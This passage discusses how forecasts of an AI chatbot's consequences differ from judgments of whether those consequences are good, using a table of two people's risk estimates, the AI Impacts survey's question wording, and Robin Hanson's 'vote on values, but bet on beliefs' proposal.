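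AI forecasts could make it much cheaper to estimate the consequences of a chatbot's advice. For example, a developer could use them to simulate outcomes for raters. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and advice depends on these questions, such as what will happen if a patient has surgery and what will happen if they don't. Good scores on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, don't show that a model can answer conditional ones.

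### Consequences and values

A developer can use forecasts to learn the likely results of an action or policy, but not whether those results would be good. When people choose between two policies, their choice combines a prediction of the results with a judgment of how good they would be.

Suppose two people are asked whether a chatbot should answer questions about mixing prescription drugs. Both value the benefit at 2 units, on some common scale, but they disagree about the risk of a serious injury:

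| | Believed chance of injury | How bad an injury would be | Expected loss | Expected loss if the chance is really 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ana and Ben both expect a loss of 1 and a benefit of 2 from a policy, so both approve of it. Then a trial shows that the chance of injury is 50%. Ana now expects a loss of 5 and objects, while Ben still approves. A record of their original choices would have shown them in complete agreement. If the developer had asked about the chance and the harm separately, it would have learned that Ana's approval depended on a belief that evidence could overturn.

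Some questions in the AI Impacts survey mix forecasts with value judgments. The survey asked how much concern various scenarios deserve, and 86% of researchers said that the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues point out that people might consider a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the answers can't show which. The survey also asked for the probability that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. Two people who expect the same future could give different answers because one of them minds it less. The questions that asked specifically about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power leave much less room for such differences.

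Separating forecasts from value judgments also makes disagreements easier to settle. Two doctors who disagree about whether a warning will send more patients to the emergency room can each state a probability and compare it with what happens. A better forecast won't help if they agree that the warning will catch 30 more emergencies and cause 2,000 needless visits, but disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

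The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using betting markets to govern countries, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, and the markets would predict which policies would raise it. The choice of policies would therefore depend heavily on the measure. If a hospital asked forecasters only about survival, they might correctly predict that a policy of aggressive treatment would save lives, but their forecasts would leave out how many patients would rather have spent their last months at home.
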